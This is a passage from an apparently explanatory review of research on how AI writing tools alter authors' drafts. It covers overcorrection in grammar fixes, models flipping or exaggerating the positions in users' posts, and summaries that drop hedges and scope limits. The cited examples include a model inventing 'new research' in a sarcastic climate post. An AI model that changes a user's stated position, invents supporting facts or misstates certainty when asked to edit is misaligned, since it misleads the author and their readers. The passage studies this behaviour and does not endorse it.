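Without feedback, the "minimal" rewrite request shifted essays almost five times as far as the grammar request did with gpt-5-mini, and about nine times as far with gemini-2.5-flash. Adding the expert's feedback to the grammar request roughly tripled the shift for both models. The models evidently responded differently to the two requests, and much of the change in the "grammar" edits made with feedback came from the feedback.

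An earlier test in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Researchers had ChatGPT correct typos and grammar in reviews of scientific papers, then estimated how much of the text AI had substantially changed. The estimate rose only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount.

These results suggest that a plain proofreading request changes little of the text. They are weaker evidence that it preserves hedges, because deleting one "perhaps" from a 500-word essay would barely affect either measure.

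### What the feedback asked for

The grammar results are hard to interpret because much of the expert feedback concerned content. In a sample message that Kashefi and colleagues print, the expert tells a writer that the essay's stance is unclear, its ideas are in an inconsistent order, and it has no rebuttal. A model given both this feedback and an instruction to revise for grammar has conflicting requests, since adding a rebuttal would follow the feedback but go beyond the instruction.

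An essay about distracted drivers seems to show this conflict. Gpt-5-mini's grammar edit adds worries about hacking, legal liability and lost driving jobs, none of which the student had mentioned. Under the experts' scoring guide, essays lose marks if they acknowledge an opposing view without exploring why people hold it. The student's second draft also adds a passage on why some drivers fear the technology. The expert had probably asked for more on the opposing view, and both the student and the model supplied it.

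Other changes in the same edit are harder to attribute to the feedback. The student had predicted that car insurance "may eventually fade", and gpt-5-mini replaced this with a prediction that insurance models and premiums "would likely change". It also changed the student's hope that traffic incidents "could eventually cease" to a substantial reduction in crashes. The new claims are more plausible, and a teacher might prefer them. But in the second draft, the student kept the hope that incidents would cease and strengthened the insurance claim, adding that insurance "would become irrelevant".

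Model edits also softened an essay opposing self-driving cars. Its author concluded that they "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help" and kept that sentence when revising. The grammar edit added "likely" and "in the near term", and the "minimal" edit replaced the conclusion with "serious trade-offs". Both changes would make the claim easier to defend, but the author hadn't asked for that.

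These examples show that a model can weaken a claim while supposedly correcting its grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the essays to represent different kinds of student writing, so we can't infer from them how common such changes are.

### Authors' revisions as a standard

The students' revisions are an imperfect standard for preservation, because the students were also trying to improve their arguments. Kashefi and colleagues had annotators classify the changes between the first and second drafts, and counted 997 changes of content and 630 of wording, spelling or organization. The students' embedding shifts were small even though they changed their arguments, partly because they kept most of their sentences and added new ones.

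One student's essay began with an accident in which a roommate's friends drove into a tree. In the first draft, the student was wary of self-driving cars but had no clear thesis. In the second, the student argued that society should not popularize the cars, partly because passengers would become less mindful of the world around them. None of gpt-5-mini's five versions contains this idiosyncratic argument.

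A model can't fairly be expected to invent that argument, but gpt-5-mini's general revision took the essay in a different direction than its author did. It supported continued development and recommended "cautious, phased adoption". When a draft's stance is unclear, improving it can require information that only the author has, so asking the author would have worked better than guessing.

A fairer test of grammar-only editing would compare the models with a copyeditor given the same instruction, or with authors correcting only the grammar in their own essays, but the essay study made neither comparison. It also used small models, and Abdulhai and colleagues label the Claude model inconsistently, as 3.5 Haiku in the charts and Haiku 4.5 beside the sample essays. Stronger models may follow a narrow instruction better, and research on grammar correction can help check this.

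### From personal experience to statistics

Abdulhai and colleagues also report a shift in the types of argument people use, from personal experience towards statistics, logic and expert opinion. In their paper, they attribute this result to the self-driving car essays in one place and to a different experiment in another. On their project page, they clarify that it comes from the latter, in which 100 people wrote about money and happiness, some with a model's help. The essays that relied heavily on statistics came from people who had the model generate much of their text, so this is evidence about drafting more than editing.

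The researchers used a narrower measure for the edited car essays. A word-counting tool called LIWC gave the edited versions higher scores for "analytic" language, meaning the vocabulary of formal and logical writing. A text can score higher without containing any new statistics.

The model does change the argument in some of the printed essays, though. The student with the injured friends says they would not buy a self-driving car, because there is "something very calming and enjoyable about driving". Gpt-5-mini's general revision replaces this reason with unresolved technical, legal and educational problems. The grammar and "minimal" versions keep the student's reason. The experts' scoring guide counts detailed personal examples in an essay's favour, so it gave the model no obvious reason to make this cut.

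The same revision keeps the story of the accident but adds causes. The student had said only that the car swerved on a windy, slippery road, but the model's version also blames "impaired driving judgment, and a momentary lapse of attention". The student later lists tiredness, distraction and alcohol as things that affect drivers in general, and the model seems to have merged that list with the story. A student who submitted this version would be accusing injured friends of something the draft never said they did.

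### Human and model editors of translations

Translators often correct a draft translation instead of starting again, so their edits can also be compared with a model's edits to the same text. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that human editors changed 52.2% of the segments in such drafts, while models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families changed between 87% and 99%.

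The human editors were also slightly more likely to revise segments that followed the original language too literally (correlation 0.03). The models more often left literal segments alone and rewrote the freer ones. If the same thing happens in ordinary editing, a model might leave a stiff sentence alone and rewrite an unusual but deliberate one. The comparison with an author's own prose is loose, however, because a translation has to be faithful to a source text.

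Heavy rewording doesn't always change the meaning. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) compared corrections that models made one segment at a time with those they made with the whole document in view. For one small model, LLaMA3-8B, the two sets of corrections differed by up to 48 points on a measure of word edits. Across the models, the two sets differed by only 0.02 to 0.27 on a score designed to track meaning, which suggests that most of the edits were rephrasings, though an average score like this can miss a lost hedge.

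Human judges can identify the worst edits. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they scored edits for similarity to the original argument and for resemblance to human editing. One of the worst edits replaced "Sorry" with a sentence about self-protection, while one of the best only changed "not mix" to "remain separate".

### Overcorrection in grammar correction

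Grammar-correction research scores models against human correctors who fixed only errors, a comparison the essay study lacks. When a model also changes text that was already grammatical, researchers call this overcorrection.

They usually measure this with precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's changes that match the human corrector's, and recall is the share of the human's changes that the model also made. If a model makes 10 changes, 6 of them match, and the human made 8, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. A combined score called F0.5 gives more weight to precision, so it penalizes unnecessary changes more than missed errors:

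F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

In this example, F0.5 is 62.5%.

Overcorrection goes back to the first chatbots. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) cites 2023 studies in which models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 swapped in synonyms and polished sentences that were already correct. The best 2023 score it lists for a prompted model on BEA-2019, a standard test of English learners' essays, is an F0.5 of 57.4. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) tried to balance GPT models' corrections by showing them an overcorrected and an undercorrected version of each sentence and asking for something in between, but the results fell short of what the researchers had hoped.

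Karpo and Chernodub tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them still overcorrected when the prompt simply asked for grammar and spelling corrections. On the BEA-2019 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision with this prompt was about 53%, so nearly half of its changes did not match the human correctors'. Some of those were presumably acceptable, since there is often more than one way to fix a sentence.

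More specific instructions made a large difference. Karpo and Chernodub told the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, listed 25 types of error they could correct, and gave eight examples. They also put several sentences in each request. Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision rose to 74%, and a further refined prompt raised it to 82%, matching the best model other researchers had trained for the task. Its F0.5 score reached 78.3, compared with 78.7 for that model. Strong models can therefore keep their edits minimal when given detailed instructions, but they may not when a user only types "fix the grammar".

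In a separate comparison on development data, the rule against paraphrasing by itself made the models miss more real errors, lowering recall by 6 to 22 percentage points. Grouping sentences reduced unnecessary changes but left more awkward phrasing. Karpo and Chernodub used unrelated sentences from learners' essays, so their results may not apply to a whole essay by a fluent writer.

Fluent writers may fare worse. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested small open models on learners' essays from BEA-2019 and on web text with fewer errors. Llama 3.1 8B's precision was 52% on the essays and 20% on the web text. When a draft has few errors, unnecessary changes make up more of the edit, so a careful writer who wants a final check could get mostly changes they don't need.

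Goto and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model correct each sentence eight times and keeping only the changes that recurred. There are few ways to correct a missing article but many ways to rephrase a sentence, so real corrections tend to recur more often than rephrasings. On the web text, where they kept only changes that appeared in all eight versions, Llama's precision rose from 20% to 38%, but its recall fell from 62% to 33%. Even this rule can't remove a change that the model makes every time, so the final text would still lose "perhaps" if all eight versions deleted it.

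## Experiments tracking an author's position on contested topics

The self-driving car essays covered only one topic, and embeddings can't separate a change of opinion from a change of style. Other experiments from 2026 scored the author's position directly, on subjects ranging from abortion to school uniforms. Models often shifted that position, and instructions to preserve it helped less than an author might hope. The experiments found different kinds of shift, partly because some of them gave the model no draft to edit.

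### Scoring a post from 0 to 1

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. One task was to improve Twitter posts. The other was to turn a one-sentence argument into a post, which is closer to drafting than editing. Both tasks included instructions to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

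For the Twitter posts, each request was to improve the post, write a more polished version, or make it more engaging. None of these is clearly a light edit, and a model could reasonably take "more engaging" as permission to be more emphatic. The main results combine all three requests, so they don't show the effect of asking only for polish.

The researchers score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They start with texts that people have labelled as for or against, and average the embeddings of each group. A new text scores higher the closer its embedding is to the "in favour" average relative to the "against" average. Five embedding models score each text, and the final score is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate models. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

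For example, one feminist wrote that trying to make the world better apparently "makes me ugly". That post scored 0.704. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, changed the phrase to "makes me unapologetically beautiful", which raised the score to 0.965, a bias of +0.261. The edit kept the author's feminist position but replaced a dry joke with a slogan. If a post opposing feminism had scored 0.2, the same positive bias would have weakened its author's position instead of strengthening it.

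The scores matched people's labels for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments, but for only 82% of the posts about feminism. The researchers used only originals that their classifier had placed on the correct side. No human readers checked the edited versions, which the researchers list as a limitation.

A change in score can also mean very little. "He became a slave to the cross that men could go free!" scored 0.165 on atheism. Gemma-3-27b, an open Google model, expanded it into a few sentences of thanks for Christ's sacrifice, and the score fell to 0.052. The new version looks more like a typical religious post, but its author hardly seems more opposed to atheism.

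### The direction of the edits

When Gemma-3-12b improved Twitter posts, it shifted them on average in favour of abortion, acknowledging climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models mostly shifted posts in similar directions, though a few of the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same team, adds that the models also shifted posts in favour of gun control and marijuana legalisation and against the death penalty.

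Most of these directions are ones that Americans would call liberal, but a bias towards both Clinton and Trump needs another explanation. The models may make posts more cheerful. When one Trump supporter wrote that liberals didn't like Trump's rise in the polls, Ministral-3-8B added a "bright" path forward built on shared dreams. A model that replaces complaints with enthusiasm will tend to favour whatever the post is about. This could also explain the result for atheism, because the atheist posts that Tsirtsis and colleagues print all attack religious beliefs, and a friendlier version would be less hostile to religion. It doesn't explain the result for the death penalty, where the models moved posts towards opposing it.

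### When an edit changes the author's side

Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude from their main analysis every edit that moved a text from one side of 0.5 to the other, reasoning that a user would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their own view. Their appendix reports how often these opinion flips happened. The table gives the rates for Gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, as percentages of edits to texts that started on each side. The first four topics are from the Twitter task and the last two are from the drafting task.

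| Topic | Gemma: against to in favour | Gemma: in favour to against | Luna: against to in favour | Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |

Gemma-3-12b reversed the position of most anti-feminist posts and almost no feminist ones, a difference too large for random scoring errors to explain. Reversals mostly went in the same direction as the smaller shifts, so excluding them probably understates the average bias. Including them did not change the study's conclusions.

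Eight of the nine models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and many are small. The exception, Gpt-5.6-luna, flipped far fewer Twitter posts than Gemma, so the highest rates in the table are probably a poor guide to the leading assistants. But Luna still flipped almost a fifth of the anti-feminist posts.

The appendix also suggests that reasoning before answering might help. The four models that do so, including luna, each flipped between 17% and 36% of anti-feminist posts, while the other five each flipped between 42% and 61%. The two groups' rates don't overlap on climate change either. But on gun control, gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, had the highest flip rate of all nine models, at 37%. The models also differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint.

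One of the printed examples shows how a flip can happen. A user wrote to the United Nations, "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING. #climatechangehoax". Ministral-3-8B's version includes "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer" and ends with #ClimateAction. The score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. The author was being sarcastic, but the model treated the alarm as sincere, replaced the hashtag that contradicted it, and invented the new research.

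Another user wrote, "Jesus is not dead , he wasn't real !not dead". Gemma-3-12b's version begins, "Jesus' story continues to inspire and challenge us today." The score on atheism fell from 0.757 to 0.108. The model replaced a denial that Jesus existed with a tribute to his influence, although the original contained no sarcasm to misread.

Both authors would probably notice. A short post gives a model much less evidence of the author's position than a paragraph that includes "I still oppose the plan", so these rates may not apply to longer texts.

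### Whether the classifier is measuring politeness

Some of the measured shifts may come from changes in tone. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four small open models to polish messages, with the instruction "Keep its meaning". After Llama-3.1-8B polished the messages, programs could still identify their topic and whether they were positive or negative almost as well as before. But a program that rated hostility kept only 42% of its original correlation with people's ratings. In one case, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

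The loss is avoidable. Qwen3-14B preserved nearly all of the information about hostility and changed only about 10% of each message, compared with 36% for Llama.

If posts against feminism were ruder than posts for it, a classifier could learn to associate politeness with support for feminism. It would then rate a polished anti-feminist post as more supportive of feminism even if its opinion hadn't changed. The printed examples show that some of the reversals are real, but not how many.

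To check their scores, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma-3-12b to support conservative or liberal views while it edited, and the bias moved in the expected directions. The bias in favour of abortion shrank and even reversed as the instruction became more conservative. This shows that the scores respond to changes in opinion, but not that an edit which preserved the opinion would score zero. Scores that were all too high by the same amount would still move in this way. Checking for such an error would require people to read the pairs of posts and judge whether the author's position had changed.

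### Whether models edit towards their own opinions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model complete a statement about each topic beginning "I believe that", and scored the completions in the same way. The opinions in these statements had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias in the models' edits. A model that writes a favourable statement about a topic is therefore somewhat more likely to favour it when editing, but the correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the edits' bias.

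Atheism was an exception. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism, but their edits tended to move posts against it. A developer who only asked a model for its opinions would therefore have predicted the wrong direction.

Even the correlation of 0.41 may be partly an artefact, because the same classifier produced both sets of scores. For example, if the classifier tends to score polished prose as more favourable to feminism, it will raise the scores of both the model's own statement about feminism and the posts the model edits.

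### How small shifts could add up

A shift of a few hundredths may not matter to any one author. Tsirtsis and colleagues mathematically modeled what happens when many people in a social network use the same tool and read each other's edited posts.

Suppose everyone in a group is slightly against a proposal, with an opinion of 0.4. They all use a tool that turns an opinion x into a post expressing 0.9x + 0.08, which is a tenth of the way from x to 0.8. One edit moves 0.4 to 0.44.

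The people in the group then read each other's posts and update their opinions. Each person puts a weight of 0.1 on their own first opinion and 0.9 on the posts they read:

new opinion = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.9 × current opinion + 0.08)

Everyone is at 0.436 after one round, 0.465 after two and 0.489 after three. The changes get smaller because the tool moves opinions less as they approach 0.8, while everyone's first opinion keeps pulling them back towards 0.4. The group settles at about 0.59, where applying the formula again changes nothing. People who started slightly against now lean slightly in favour, and the total shift of 0.19 is 4.7 times the effect of one edit.

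In the general formula, λ is the weight people put on their first opinion, and m is the multiplier in the edit (0.9 in this example):

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × shift from one edit

This version assumes that everyone has the same λ and that each person receives as much influence as they exert. The result depends heavily on λ. If people put a weight of 0.3 on their first opinion, the group settles at about 0.48, still slightly against. With a weight of 0.6, the long-run shift is smaller than the shift from a single edit.

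The researchers also ran simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using the shifts they had measured for Gemma-3-12b instead of a simple formula. When 60% of simulated users had the model edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit.

Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that people form opinions by averaging what they read, that readers take an edited post as the author's real view, that users never reject an edit, and that no news reaches anyone from outside the network. Earlier experiments with people and real-world data support the underlying model of how opinions spread, but the AI editor is the researchers' own addition. Their calculation shows that small biases could grow, not that they have, and they call for a large study on an actual platform to measure the editor's real effect. LinkedIn has since removed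 its button for improving posts, which was one of their main examples.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the "Explain this post" button on X, which has the Grok model add context to other people's posts. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one line in X's instructions about challenging mainstream narratives. Because Grok was explaining posts rather than editing them, this is weak evidence about whether a model preserves a user's draft, but a company's hidden instructions to a writing tool could presumably have a similar effect.

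### Moderate positions

An edit can also distort an author's position without reversing it, for example by turning "I'm against this, on balance" into "this is outrageous". *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish moderate positions from strong ones.

Researchers gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. The same model, with no memory of the assignment, then read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. They repeated this 100 times for each stance on each of 112 propositions, with nine models.

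This experiment gives the model only a proposition and a stance, with no draft to preserve, so it doesn't test editing. The task is more like answering a user who says "write something against the fuel tax" than editing a paragraph the user pastes in. A real draft would give the model much better evidence of how strongly its author feels.

The researchers' main measure is the stance preservation rate, the share of cases where the stance read back matches the one assigned. The table shows this rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, first with the standard prompt and then with the most successful remedy.

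| Assigned stance | Standard prompt | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0.996 | 0.961 |
| Agree | 0.147 | 0.722 |
| Neutral | 0.703 | 0.607 |
| Disagree | 0.136 | 0.666 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.982 | 0.918 |
| Average | 0.593 | 0.775 |

GPT-5.4 averaged 0.593, but it almost always preserved strong positions and usually lost moderate ones. It read arguments that started from "agree" back as "agree strongly" 78% of the time, and those that started from "disagree" back as "disagree strongly" 86% of the time. None of the nine models averaged above 0.7 with the standard prompt. All except Llama-4-Maverick did worst on "agree" or "disagree".

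The task may explain some of this, because a hundred words of reasons for a fuel tax can sound strongly in favour even if the writer only leans that way, especially without a phrase such as "on balance". But all nine models moved moderate stances towards the extreme more often than they moved extreme ones towards the middle, and Liu and colleagues point out that difficulty in judging strength alone wouldn't produce such a consistent pattern.

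The errors could come from the writing or from the reading, and only writing errors would damage an author's text. To find out which, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". All 20 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written for "disagree" sounded like "disagree" to most of the readers, but GPT-5.4 read them as "disagree strongly", so the errors in this case came from its reading.

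Most of the readers took all 20 arguments for "agree" as disagreeing with the proposition, so GPT-5.4 had already reversed the position when it wrote them. One of them opens, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." This proposition was unusual, because GPT-5.4 reversed "agree" in only about 8% of cases across all 112 propositions.

The models' reading errors matter for research on editing because researchers often use models to judge whether an edit preserved a text's meaning. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human readers 47% of the time, compared with 74% for individual readers. A model that reads "disagree" as "disagree strongly" could miss an edit that made the same change.

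### Attempts to keep the position in place

Liu and colleagues first tried several remedies on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that averaged 0.570. They gave it worked examples, shuffled the order of the answers, and asked it to check its work against the assigned stance. None changed the average by more than about 0.02.

Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work raised its average from 0.593 to 0.613, and asking it to do so as an impartial reviewer raised it to 0.637. Also having the model reason at medium effort before answering raised the average much further, to 0.775. This fits the tentative finding from the Twitter posts that reasoning models flip fewer opinions. But adding reasoning also lowered the rate for neutral stances from 0.721 to 0.607, so an undecided author would have been worse off.

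Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested remedies with real writers. In their main experiment, 1,501 people in Britain wrote about political propositions balanced between left and right. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points, or from just a number showing how much the writer agreed. The writers could edit the result, and about 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

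On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. These averages cover all three kinds of input, and the effect of editing a finished paragraph is probably smaller. Across 20 ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only a number, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" one.

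In a follow-up experiment that used bullet points, telling the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the increase in extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In a more elaborate method, the researchers had the model write several versions, predicted how extreme each version and the writer's own text would seem, and chose the version closest to the writer's text. This cut the increase to 3.4 points, but the writers liked the results less, partly because the texts also seemed less clear and confident.

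Authors may not catch these changes. In the main experiment, participants edited the AI text only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. This somewhat supports the network model's assumption that people publish the tool's output as is, though participants had less at stake than someone posting under their own name.

### Why the experiments find different shifts

Models push posts towards one side of an issue in the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, and push positions towards the extremes in those by Liu and by Röttger. Both can happen at once. Suppose an edit moves every text 5 points in favour of some policy, regardless of the author's position. A supporter at 70 moves to 75 and seems more extreme, while an opponent at 30 moves to 35 and seems less extreme. Röttger and colleagues' average would show no change in extremity, even though every text had moved in the same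 direction.

If editing moves supporters' scores from 70 to 75 and opponents' from 30 to 25, the average directional bias is zero, but both sides sound more extreme. A good test of an editing tool would therefore report both the directional bias and the change in extremity, separately for each side.

Other research has found that positions can soften when people write with a model. Abdulhai and colleagues gave examples of edits that weakened a student's opposition to self-driving cars, and also found that heavy users of a model wrote more neutral essays. The type of text may explain part of the difference in results, because a model may strengthen the position in a persuasive post but add opposing views when revising an essay.

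Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, found that after ChatGPT's release, liberals' and conservatives' comments on a large Reddit forum moved further apart politically while becoming less hostile. An edit that makes a text more polite may therefore also make its author's position more extreme, though the study examined replies and couldn't observe who had used a model.

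### Whether unpopular positions change more

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a position's popularity, because none compares popular and unpopular positions that are equally strong, clear and polite.

A position's popularity with the public doesn't seem to predict very well which way the models move a text. Climate sceptics' posts lost their position far more often than posts by people who accept climate change, but the sceptics' posts may also have been more sarcastic or hostile, which could explain some of the difference. The models moved texts against the death penalty, although American polls have usually found more support for it than opposition.

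Liu and colleagues' propositions have a similar problem. Few people think that AI should be abandoned, and GPT-5.4 argued against the idea when it was assigned "agree". But when it was assigned "agree strongly", it argued for the idea every time, so unpopularity can't fully explain the reversal. The researchers also noticed that models often reversed a stance when the proposition contained a word such as "ban", or when the argument involved several negatives. Unpopular proposals are often worded that way, so the wording may cause some of the errors.

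There is better evidence that AI assistance changes tentative writing more than confident writing. In Röttger and colleagues' main experiment, it raised the perceived confidence of the least confident-sounding writers by about 18 points, and of the most confident-sounding by under 3. Part of that gap is probably regression to the mean, because some paragraphs will have scored low by chance and would score higher with new readers anyway. Still, AI assistance is a greater risk to an author who hedges than to one who doesn't, whether or not most people share the author's view.

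*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that models represent minority opinions less well when they summarize many people's views. This evidence is suggestive for editing, but the task is different because a model summarizing many people has to choose between them, while an editor has only one author to represent.

A position's popularity also depends on the group. The library committee member is outnumbered on her committee, but many people elsewhere would presumably agree with her about weekday mornings. A model's training data may reflect public opinion on library hours, but her colleagues' views are available to the model only if she mentions them.

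Researchers could give a model two copies of her paragraph, identical except that one says most of the committee agrees with her and the other says most of it disagrees. If the model softened "I still oppose the plan" more often in the second copy, the difference could only come from her being in the minority. They would have to check separately whether the model kept her reasons, because it could state her opposition just as strongly and still replace the emptiest-hour test with a point about pensioners.

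## Experiments on whether hedges and limits survive shortening

The committee member opposes the weekend plan, but she limits her claims: she says only that weekday mornings "may" matter more, and her visitor counts cover six weeks. A model that shortens her paragraph could keep her opposition and lose both limits. Researchers have tested for such losses in summaries of scientific papers, notes that AI agents store, and company reports, rather than in people's own drafts. The results are still useful because each task required choosing which words to cut.

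### Summaries that claim more than the study

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether ten models broadened the conclusions of scientific texts when summarizing them. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks among young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

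Peters and Chin-Yee call a conclusion generalized if it does at least one of three things. It may describe a whole category without a quantity, as in "children like sweets", which doesn't specify whether some, most or all children do. It may state a result in the present tense, so that it seems to hold beyond the people in the study. Or it may recommend an action. For example, one abstract said its results supported using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary said the diet "should be considered".

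The researchers collected 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts, on which they tested the newer models, and shows how many texts contained a generalized conclusion. The accuracy prompt was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
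|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their results as odds ratios, which can sound larger than the differences they describe. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 20 to 80 (0.25) for the original abstracts and 65 to 35 (1.86) for ChatGPT-4o's summaries. The odds ratio is about 7.4, although the number of generalized conclusions slightly more than tripled.

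Across all the models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. In summaries of full articles, the odds were 6.72 times as high as in the articles, and 4.85 times as high as in summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so a much shorter text doesn't have to make broader claims. But these experts were writing for other experts, and a university press office might do worse. The comparison with human writers also included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is only weak evidence that it preserved the limits, because the difference, 40 against 20, narrowly missed statistical significance.

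Asking for accuracy made the results worse overall, multiplying the odds of a generalized conclusion by 1.90. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like "don't think of a pink elephant", but they haven't tested this. The prompt also didn't mention scope, so "dulaglutide is effective" could count as accurate. That would explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made the results worse.

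The measure is strict enough to count a change from past to present tense as a generalization. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest it "does not significantly increase" them. Many authors would accept this change, but their readers may interpret such sentences more broadly than the authors do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees to rate research conclusions, including unquantified ones such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged the unquantified conclusions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them higher still.

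A summary can also add a hedge while it removes a limit. One study found that, within 90 days of a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more blood clots than patients on enoxaparin. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" after such operations. The summary added the hedge "suggests" but omitted the 90-day period and the restriction to osteoarthritis. Anyone checking a shortened text therefore has to look for hedges and scope limits separately.

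### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models mostly generalized more than older ones, but they collected their last summaries in March 2025, so the trend is a poor guide to current assistants.

The closest evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who measured certainty rather than scope. Models rewrote single scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* in one task and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports in another. The table shows how often the largest models tested changed the certainty of the original, as judged by another model.

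| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

All three models raised the certainty of radiology sentences more often than they lowered it. In the news task, GPT-5.4 lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Newspaper style presumably explains some of the changes, but when Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to human-written news texts about the same findings, only 23.9% differed in certainty from the original.

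Belem and colleagues also had smaller models summarize, paraphrase and simplify whole documents. In 500 academic abstracts, the models changed the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. These tasks are closer to shortening a draft than the single-sentence ones, but the researchers haven't fully checked their whole-document scoring against human readers. In the single-sentence tasks, differences in length did not fully explain the changes in certainty, so a model may strengthen a claim even when it has room to keep the hedge.

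Belem and colleagues got better results with more specific instructions than the request for accuracy produced in the 2025 experiment. They told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and preserve the original certainty. Together, these instructions reduced the share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common. That removes the average bias but doesn't help an author much, because the errors in her one edit don't cancel out.

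The two studies also had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Setting it to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment but increased changes in certainty in Belem and colleagues' experiment. Both results could be right, since the studies measured different things, but together the results give no clear reason to prefer a low setting.

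The loss of scope limits is therefore well documented for models up to early 2025, and changes in certainty for models up to mid-2026. Whether the latest assistants still broaden conclusions when they summarize is an open question.

### Dropped claims and claims kept as bare fact

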